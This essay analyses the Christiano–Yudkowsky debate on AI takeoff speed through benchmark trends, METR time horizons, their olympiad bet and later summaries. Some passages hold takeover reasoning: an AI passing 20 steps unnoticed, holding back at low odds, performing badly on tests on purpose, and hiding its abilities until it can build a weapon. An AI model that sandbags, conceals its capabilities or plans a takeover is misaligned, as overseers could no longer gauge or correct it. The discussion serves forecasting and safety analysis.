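Changes to an index can also create or remove a step in its scores. When Astra came out, OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed a finding that it performed about as well as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A few days later, on a revised version of that index, Astra scored 53, six points more than Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By 17 November, Astra scored 57 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored five points higher, according to Artificial Analysis'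 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra's rise from 53 to 57 is more likely to come from another change to the index than from OpenAI improving the model.

None of this confirms Christiano's suggestion in November that the pace of progress doubled during 2026. The highest score on Epoch's index rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. METR found a faster pace when it assessed Anthropic that autumn, but it used Anthropic's own version of the index, according to Globaia, a website that summarised the assessment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's figure was higher than the one in Anthropic's system card mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Progress inside the company may therefore have sped up before this showed in its released models.

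### Longer and longer tasks

METR's *time horizon* is easier to interpret than an index. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's time horizon is the estimated time those people need for tasks that the AI completes half the time.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
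| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

The first four horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, a small change compared with a 200-fold rise in three years.

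Exponential growth in the time horizon is consistent with how errors compound over multi-step tasks. If errors are independent, an AI that is 90% reliable per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps without an error. At 99% reliability the figure is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 690. If steps also take similar amounts of time, the time horizon roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves. An AI could therefore go from tasks of minutes to tasks of days without gaining a new kind of ability.

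The measured growth rate of AI's time horizon depends heavily on the starting date. In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the tasks AI completes 80% of the time. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 58 hours at the slowest of these rates, 116 hours at the institute's rate, and 275 hours at the fastest.

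METR can no longer tell which rate is right. In the spring of 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", but it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the model could be on the trend or far above it. The main measure of this ability reached its limit when models were becoming strong enough to matter to the dispute.

Agents have much shorter time horizons on real research tasks than on METR's tasks, but the growth is similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The 50% horizon in October was therefore probably around three hours, while METR had already measured at least 16 hours on its own tasks. But the agents did better on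 the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If that pattern extends to still longer tasks, the horizon doubled every three to four months, close to METR's recent rates.

### The fastest rises

Among major benchmarks, scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which an AI must work out the rules for itself. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 3 September.

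OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the same model. The foundation also got that figure when it used different supporting software, including OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, but it uses 63% for comparisons with earlier models. By either figure, a model in March looked incapable of the task, and six months later another model did most or nearly all of it.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took longer. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, and 88% for Fable 5, from June. In September Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems, and then the last one. The test had changed here as well. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4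 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026.

Both rises look steadier when measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds grew about 86-fold in four months as the score rose from 0.5% to 30%, then about fourfold in six weeks as it rose to 63%, so they roughly tripled each month in both periods. On Tier 4, they grew about 1.5-fold a month before April 2026 and 1.8- or 1.9-fold a month afterwards, which suggests a mild acceleration, though the corrected problems may account for it. Each curve has only a few points, and Yudkowsky could repeat his complaint that people who like smooth graphs can always find one. Still, extending the ARC-AGI-3 trend in odds from July could have come close to predicting September's result.

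One jump in robotics scores in the autumn of 2026 fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%. The odds of success rose almost fivefold between the two Fable versions, but only 1.8-fold on a test of large programming tasks. Fable 5.2 could reportedly also do robot tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do. But a single skill is weak evidence for a core of general intelligence, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the training changed. OpenAI also caught up quickly. Its GPT-6.2 models scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on the robotics test that Artificial Analysis ran in November.

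### How long AI stays in the human range

Chess programs took about 30 years to go from weak to top human play. Mac Hack, written at MIT, entered human tournaments in 1967 and played like a weak club player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs took about as long, even with AlphaGo's jump at the end.

Progress in programming contests was much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 in the bottom 5% of competitors on Codeforces, a website that ranks people by how well they solve timed programming puzzles. The company's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) placed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, above 11% of competitors, and a version of o1 tuned for contests above 93%. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. This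 was 16 months after GPT-4o's release and 30 months after GPT-4's.

These estimates are rough. People who enter programming contests are better at programming than almost everyone else, so AI spent longer in the full human range than the figures suggest. OpenAI also tested its own models and could give them a lot of computing power. But no plausible correction would raise the estimate from two years to thirty.

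Christiano was right that AI would pass through the human range in steps, with weaker models on sale along the way, but it did so quickly. His own theory may help explain the speed. Heavy investment should make large jumps rarer, but it also makes ordinary progress faster. When Mac Hack was new, a handful of people worked on computer chess with very little computing power, whereas by 2024 companies were spending billions of dollars on language models. A school or employer that takes three years to change its rules would have missed the whole period in which AI performed like an average contestant.

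### Whether reasoning models and hacking broke the trend

The first reasoning models were a clear step up from earlier models. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, while the best earlier model had scored 130. At the 6 points a year typical of ordinary models, that gain would have taken 13 months, but it took 12 weeks. By AI Impacts' method, o1-mini was about ten months ahead of trend. That is a long time in this industry, but far short of the ten years AI Impacts required for a substantial jump.

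Other developers soon caught up. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model stronger than o1-mini in January 2025, and the next month OpenAI's own GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, also passed o1-mini's score. The lasting change was faster progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Epoch links both changes to reasoning models, but the first came five months before OpenAI released one, so part of it probably had another cause.

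The change in rate doesn't fully fit either man's view. A forecaster who extended the 2023 trend would have underestimated the gains of the next two years by almost half, so smooth progress didn't make AI predictable. The new method resembles the kind of trick that Yudkowsky said could make a system start working, but it didn't put one project far ahead, and it first appeared in weak versions that anybody could pay to use. If the decisive idea arrives in the same way, the takeoff will be gradual, though perhaps twice as fast as forecasters expected the year before.

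AI models' hacking ability also improved faster in 2026 than its earlier trend, according to the AI Security Institute. OpenAI first classed a model as "High" risk in this field in February, as a precaution, and classed one as "Critical" in September. A model enters a category when it crosses a threshold, so reaching two categories in seven months could reflect either a sudden jump or steady improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill.

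Astra's perfect score may partly reflect its memory of known flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's sceptical review of the published figures, notes that the score falls from 100% to 39% on a version of the benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws, which a model could have read about in training. In the institute's test of unauthorised attacks, the odds of success rose about sixfold in the two months between Sol and Astra, but that compares only two models.

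The evidence on hacking therefore suggests faster improvement, with at least one model at each stage. Any of these tests could miss an AI that deliberately performed badly, the case Yudkowsky worries about most.

### Why steady scores don't guarantee steady effects

High scores have so far had less effect on ordinary work than one might expect. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch's office to six models, including the top two on Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Zvi's summary of the November interview with Christiano includes the question of why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if, as METR had found, AI progress had doubled. Although models' hacking ability rose steeply, cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5 came out in June, according to an Epoch analysis linked in *The Epoch Brief*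 (Stewart, 2026). Defenders may have been using the same models to close security holes, or attackers may have been slow to adopt them.

The effects could also arrive more suddenly than the scores rise. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten abilities and a job requires all of them. Gaining the last ability raises the index no more than gaining the first did, but the AI can't do the job until it has all ten. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a similar idea behind that scenario, which he helped write. His co-author Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train that ability.

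A company may also start using AI for a job only once the price falls far enough. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index in November at about 15% of the cost per task. A company that couldn't afford to use Astra for a job in September might have started using Sol for it ten weeks later, even though the best score available at that price had been rising gradually for years.

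Benchmarks also can't measure ability beyond their hardest problem. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic has shortened the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, the problem was far harder than anything in FrontierMath Tier 4. But Astra had already solved every problem in that set by September, so scores on it can't show whether the later advance was gradual or sudden.

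The dispute is about effects that would be hard to see in advance even if ability rose smoothly. Suppose an AI could take over only by completing 20 steps without anyone noticing. If its reliability per step rose from 90% to 99%, its chance of success would rise from 12% to 82%. People could plot that improvement in a laboratory test by counting failed attempts, but outside the laboratory there would be none to count, because an AI that wanted to survive wouldn't try at 12%. Testers could still measure the steps one at a time, as Christiano would recommend, provided they knew which steps to measure and the AI did its best on the test.

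## The bets they tried to make and how the predictions turned out

If the most important step may never show up in a test, the next best evidence is how well Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast events that everyone can see. In September 2021 they looked for such events to bet on, but made no bet. That November they exchanged predictions about a mathematics contest for teenagers, which became their only bet, though Christiano thought it had little to do with takeoff.

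### Why so few bets were possible

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky hesitated because he expected their predictions to be similar. In the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that each of them thinks his own view fits the present world well, so each would forecast the next few years by extending the trends he sees. His example was the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, which had been getting shorter. If Christiano bet that this would continue, Yudkowsky would object that the trend fit his own view and that Christiano's theory should predict a constant time. Christiano would reply that anyone can extend a trend they see on a graph.

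To get around this, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, suggested that the two men pick a basket of performance measures and bet on how many would beat the trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle the terms. He expects a measurable trend to continue at least one more time, partly because developers work to raise whatever people measure. He thought people's own sense of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

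Yudkowsky was more interested in finding AI questions on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. If Christiano beat them, Yudkowsky would accept that Christiano's style of reasoning worked, even if the questions were unrelated to takeoff. Christiano was willing to bet against superforecasters but did not know whether they had made any public bets on AI.

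Both then tried working backwards from their pictures of the end. Yudkowsky named events that would make the world look more like Christiano's, though his own view did not rule them out:

- somebody invests $50 billion in one AI model, or, much more strongly, $10 trillion;
- ordinary, fairly good programmers earn $20 million a year.

Yudkowsky said this put Christiano slightly in his debt, and asked what would make Christiano worry that the world worked as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano said he would worry if AI could run a factory that builds factories with hardly any effect on the economy, or if it could replace human programmers while total investment in improving it stayed small. He would also worry if a single DeepMind demonstration created ten times as much value as the company spent on research, or if AI stopped improving as developers made it bigger, until one clever idea made "crazy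 stuff happen".

These lists show what each man would find surprising, but most of the items make poor bets. Christiano didn't expect ordinary programmers ever to earn that much, and he thought people would have to face the danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. Yudkowsky noticed that his own examples gave Christiano ways to win but had no deadlines, so Yudkowsky could never win by waiting. The growth bet Christiano later offered needed a special clause for the same reason. When Christiano wrote up the olympiad bet, he added that they had also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, and had found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

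### Who could claim a good record

Christiano said he wanted to bet largely out of frustration. Yudkowsky kept saying that people like Christiano "get surprised by reality", which Christiano thought was nonsense. He argued that if his way of reasoning fails in practice, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future case where it would fail. Christiano could then either explain why the reasoning doesn't apply there or take the bet. If they agreed about everything observable and differed only about the most powerful AI, neither had a better record.

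Yudkowsky complained that gradualists explain events well only afterwards. Anyone can now fit the Wright Flyer into a long story about travel, but he knew of nobody who had used such a story at the time to make impressive predictions. He noted that superforecasters had failed to predict AlphaGo's success. When he and Christiano discussed "Takeoff Speeds", he wrote that reality had been "trending well to the Eliezer side of Eliezer", meaning that AI was developing even less like Hanson's forecast than he had expected. He also considered having his $6,000 retirement account follow Christiano's investment advice, so that he would notice if it worked.

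Christiano's argument is stronger. Yudkowsky's examples may show that people are bad at predicting inventions, but they give no reason to prefer his forecasts, because he hadn't published probabilities for those events beforehand either. His complaint about hindsight applies to both of them. When a later event looks like a jump, Yudkowsky can count it as a success, and Christiano can reply that nobody was seriously trying to improve that measure. Christiano predicted almost exactly this exchange, with Yudkowsky pointing to new applications that nobody had been tracking and Christiano answering that they weren't very valuable.

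Yudkowsky later softened the charge. He said that when he tried to use this style of thought himself, it explained even the past poorly, and he couldn't see why it implied one thing and not another. This is a fair report of his confusion, but it isn't a prediction that anyone can score.

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to work on three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and the score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year.

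Christiano had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 he first thought an AI gold medal by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate within days, after looking at real problems and medal thresholds, and settled on 8% for a gold at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky, who had done less work on the question, said "at least 16%". Christiano published the bet in February 2022 and invited Yudkowsky to give a higher probability, so that the result would count for more. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated the estimate as exactly 16%.

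A commenter thought most deep-learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. This bothered Christiano, who would have preferred Yudkowsky's opinion to be the unusual one. But public forecasts were much more cautious. In a series quoted in Zvi's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the median date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. To avoid arguing about which problem that was, he set a rule in advance. The hardest problem would normally be problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things). Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

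The rule for choosing the hardest problem mattered in 2024. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which was algebra that year, but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics. The attempt would have failed the time limit anyway, because the programs took days over some problems.

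The deadline was less precise. Christiano had taken his wording from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for an AI that could win a gold medal, and he required developers to build the system before the contest. Yudkowsky had objected to the challenge's rule that they also publish the code by then, and said he would stand by his figure for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

This mattered to traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on the bet. In early 2025 some traders argued that a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. He later commented that he would have put the chance at about 10% if AI developers had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

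In the same comment, he explained how he would decide. An AI could produce many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one to submit. It would get no credit for a partial answer, and it had to finish within four and a half hours each day. A company could not run a hundred separate attempts and announce only the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

### How much the bet could prove

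Christiano measured the result in bits. A forecaster earns one bit of credit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability the other forecaster did. In general, the credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 | log2(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bit to Christiano |

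Someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally before the bet, and judged them on it alone, would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. After no gold, they would trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano would gain less because a forecaster deserves little credit for predicting that an unlikely event won't happen.

Before the contests, neither outcome seemed likely to settle much. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or 0.05 bit. If 8% was right, Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bit. At that rate, whoever was right would have needed 20 or 25 similar bets on unrelated subjects to expect a one-bit lead. Christiano wrote that more bets would be better, but that he would take what he could get.

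One reader thought even these figures were far too generous. He would have given Yudkowsky only 1.05 times as much weight after a win, rather than twice as much, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

He had nevertheless said that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. In odds, these are increases by factors of 2.3 and 2. He also said a gold would suggest that his forecasts were too confident in general.

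If he gave an AI gold an 8% chance and would have raised his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50% after one, he should have lowered it to about 28% without one. Four years without a gold would therefore have told him almost nothing about takeoff, even though a gold would have been a useful warning.

### July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems of that year's olympiad and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. It had no solution to problem 6. According to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked in ordinary language, without tools or the internet, and kept to the contest's time limits. Three former medallists graded each proof, and OpenAI counted a score only when all three agreed.

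Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, from solving the same five problems. The olympiad's own graders had marked the model's proofs, and the olympiad president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result. Google had given the model extra time to think, a collection of solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results directly with those of students. A team that can choose its best attempt, or quietly withdraw after doing badly, will look better than a student who has to hand in whatever he wrote. This is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's result, since the company organised its own test. The objection is weaker for Google's result, and the bet required only one valid gold.

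The market's probability of a yes had fallen from around 85% earlier in the year to near 40% just before OpenAI's announcement. It then resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and Yudkowsky won his bit. The argument about the deadline didn't affect who won, because a gold in July satisfied both versions. At the 10% Christiano would have given the looser version, Yudkowsky would still have earned about 0.7 bit.

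Christiano gave his best explanation of his error before the contest. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most. His final number was probably also too low because he wanted to stay consistent with his early guesses. But he didn't think this was the main reason, because public progress in mathematics had "genuinely been near the 90th percentile" of what he expected. A forecaster who gives something an 8% chance should expect it to happen when progress is roughly that fast, so one gold medal doesn't show that 8% was a bad estimate.

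### What the unsolved problem changes

Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest problem under Christiano's rule. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests, and none did. He had also written that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, without solving the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less. That is what happened. He never said how much less, so his stated probability of a sudden takeoff should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

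Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal itself was nearly uninformative. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. The sixth problem was rated 50, which had happened only twice before in that period.

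AI had already solved harder problems. Google's Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the new models mostly took the obvious approach on the five easier problems. They needed paragraphs of algebra on the first, where a student can see that removing one line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Epoch was more impressed by their reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and wrote five complete proofs in a form that no computer could check automatically.

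A former medallist had described this situation in a 2022 comment on the bet. He wrote that five of the six problems in the 2015 olympiad suited machines, so a specialised AI might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. He thought Christiano had put the chance of gold too close to the chance of solving the hardest problem. Christiano found this plausible. He already believed that one lucky set of problems in four contests could be enough for an AI to win gold, which was why he had raised his estimate for gold so much.

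Yudkowsky's win stands despite Epoch's argument, which compares July 2025 with the spring of 2025. The bet compared July 2025 with early 2022, when the best systems were far from any medal. The lack of surprise in the final step is evidence about how AI reached gold. AlphaProof had come within a point of gold a year earlier, the models on sale in 2025 could solve some of the medium problems, and two companies reached the same score within days of each other. Harmonic, a much smaller company, also solved the five easier problems. Given this sequence, the bet looks like a win for Yudkowsky on speed and for Christiano on gradualness.

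An OpenAI researcher said the result surprised many of his colleagues and came from a research idea that few people had believed in. This detail favours Yudkowsky more, because the idea resembles the neglected trick in his stories. However, Google reached the same score with a somewhat different method.

Christiano had warned from the start that the bet was mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. It couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. It also didn't test whether investors rush into economically important AI, because proving theorems earned little money. Both men were optimistic about similar methods.

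This fits poorly with his promise to raise the probability of a sudden takeoff by 20 percentage points. His reason was that a gold medal would suggest takeoff depends on "sociological facts and engineering effort" more than on smooth scaling. He thought the most likely winner was a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold for gold. That would have fitted his reasoning, since it would have meant somebody had finally put effort into a neglected field. But general language models won, and OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the olympiad. If that is right, the field caught up mainly because general AI improved, which is a better reason to expect powerful AI soon than to expect it suddenly.

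### The other forecasts

The 2021 conversations contain several more predictions clear enough to check, although the two men never turned them into bets.

| Claim | Who | What happened | How clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants become steadily more useful | Christiano | They improved every year, and steeply from 2025 | Fairly clear, but Yudkowsky had allowed for it |
| Nvidia's markup on chips shrinks | Christiano | It grew | A miss so far |
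| The world ends before regulators approve true self-driving cars | Yudkowsky | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several US cities | Partial miss |
| Investment in AI grows towards trillions of dollars | Christiano | Hundreds of billions a year | Well on the way, but incomplete |
| Single ideas worth more than four times the computing power become rare | Christiano; Yudkowsky expected more of them | Reasoning models may be one | Disputable |
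| A machine proves the Riemann Hypothesis before world growth reaches a sustained 7% | Christiano gave 1 in 3 | Neither has clearly happened | Open |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, but that share doesn't measure the code's value. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would steadily become more useful, and releases and downloads are better tests of that than the amount of code written. Yudkowsky had declined to rule out either stagnation or rapid adoption, so the lack of stagnation counts only slightly against him.

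Christiano was more clearly wrong about Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Its annual accounts show that its gross margin rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025, which means it went from charging about 2.9 times its direct costs to charging four times. Competitors have had strong reason to undercut it, but Fortune reported in August 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96 billion. This suggests that heavy investment in a field can continue for years without removing one company's advantage, which is the kind of market Yudkowsky described. Nvidia's markup also leaves room for a jump, because if it disappeared quickly, the same budgets would buy up to four times as many chips.

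Yudkowsky's remark about self-driving cars was more an illustration of his view of regulators than a formal forecast. He thought an AI that could drive couldn't put cars on the road unless it could also manipulate bureaucrats. In August 2023 California's regulator let Waymo, Google's sister company, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, without being manipulated into it. Yudkowsky could reply that a taxi confined to certain cities isn't what he meant by a true self-driving car. Waymo's permit also doesn't disprove his broader claim that slow regulatory approval keeps new technology from raising growth much.

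Total AI investment favours Christiano, but Yudkowsky's own threshold was $50 billion in a single model, and companies rarely disclose what one model costs. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, which was the smaller threshold Christiano had been willing to bet on.

The prediction about single ideas is the most relevant to takeoff and the hardest to score. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. He conceded that the Transformer had easily exceeded this, since the original paper reported savings of about 100-fold for translating English into German and 10-fold for English into French. But he didn't expect more gains of that size, while Yudkowsky did.

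Reasoning models are the obvious test of Christiano's limit. The first of them was about ten months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch's capabilities index. If computing power and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, ten months of progress is equivalent to multiplying it by eight to ten, well above the limit. But at the faster pace since 2024, the same gain in score takes about four and a half months, equivalent to multiplying effective compute by roughly two and a half. The first figure is probably fairer, because reasoning models themselves caused much of the later speed-up. The comparison also ignores the extra computing that reasoning models use to answer each question.

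The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, came up because Yudkowsky wanted an event that could happen before the economy changed, so that he could say "SEE!" while there was still a year or two left. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove it before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years or so, and 65% if it came much later. Since Yudkowsky expected no such growth, the two were estimating nearly the same event.

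If a machine proof comes while world growth is still ordinary, Yudkowsky gains about a quarter of a bit, log2(0.40/0.33), on his lower estimate, or nearly one bit on his higher one. But the day after giving his own estimate, Christiano said that a proof wouldn't surprise him much, because 7% growth would come near the end of his scenario, leaving plenty of time for a proof before then. Yudkowsky also had doubts about the test, because he suspected that the methods of 2021 might be enough to prove the Riemann Hypothesis while still far from general intelligence.

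## How others have described the disagreement

The transcripts containing these forecasts are long, unedited and hard to follow, so many people know the dispute only from summaries. Those summaries differ on what Christiano and Yudkowsky are arguing about, and the labels for the two sides have also caused confusion.

### Scott Alexander's account

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which Alexander published in April 2022, is the best-known summary. He divides Yudkowsky's case into two parts. In the first, AI improves smoothly but outsiders can't tell, because regulators hold up useful systems and capable systems hide what they can do. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to hide its abilities for a year. In the second, the improvement itself is abrupt,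 as it seems to have been between apes and humans. The transcripts support this division, which is useful because evidence against one part does not refute the other.

Alexander also shows how a steady process can feel sudden. He imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about progress on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. At that rate, it goes from 5 to 66 in less than two and a half years, so even someone who found the right measure would have little time to persuade anybody else.

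He probably overstates the importance of recursive self-improvement when he says it is the topic Yudkowsky most wants to discuss. He cites a partly imagined argument between Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether minds running a million times faster than ours would still take a year and a half to develop their next generation of chips. In about 21 hours, such minds would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. This is a strong reply to Kurzweil, but Christiano also expects AI to shorten the time between improvements. Soares later said that self-improvement was not a crux for him.

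Alexander found Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction confusing and offered a different argument on Christiano's behalf. He reasoned that before AI research needs no human labour, it will need only 0.001 hours per breakthrough, so removing that last bit won't make much difference. The arithmetic supports this, since one person working 2,000 hours a year could then provide the labour for two million breakthroughs. But it doesn't show how quickly the figure will fall to 0.001, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

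His description of a sudden takeoff is misleading where he says that whoever has the first transformative AI will have complete control over the process. Yudkowsky expects the AI to take control, and its makers to die with everyone else.

Alexander also writes that the worlds the two men predict "look the same until you are dead". This explains why they found it hard to bet on the next few years. Over a longer period, though, it contradicts his summary of Christiano, who expects world output to double in the space of four years while people are still alive.

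Alexander's verdict on who won is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". After the debate, the probability on the forecasting site Metaculus that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about four points to 69%. That is almost exactly the 70% implied by Christiano's own estimate. Alexander also cites a reader survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), in which the median moved from 5 to 7. He calls the results similar, but a median of 7 is well on Yudkowsky's side, so the survey supports only the "Eliezer directionally" half of his verdict.

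### What readers objected to

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, made the best objection to the gradual view in a 2021 argument among commenters on the debate, which Alexander quotes in his post. Matthew Barnett had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern answered that trends don't continue by themselves. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the overall trend lasts only as long as somebody keeps finding new methods. He added that scores on this test don't explain why a model at 0.80 is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.

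Yudkowsky joined in, asking what it means to be a gradualist about abilities that have no known relation to the smooth trend. He compared this gradualism to a shell game in which people point to a smooth curve and then promise that something else will be smooth too. Christiano called this "totally bogus". He offered to predict the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does, or its score on any current benchmark, and invited Yudkowsky to propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. This offer answers the charge that Christiano's view predicts nothing, but it doesn't answer Gwern's point, because a forecaster can be right about every published score and still not know which score would mean an AI is dangerous.

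One reader of Alexander's post suggested that AlphaGo's rating might have risen continuously inside DeepMind, while everyone else saw a program appear from nowhere and beat Lee Sedol. Another thought that one well-funded team had created AlphaGo by combining, in the right way, main ingredients that were already in public papers. This reader considered that neither a leap in technology nor a series of small steps, and thought general AI might arrive the same way, after years in which each ingredient looked harmless on its own.

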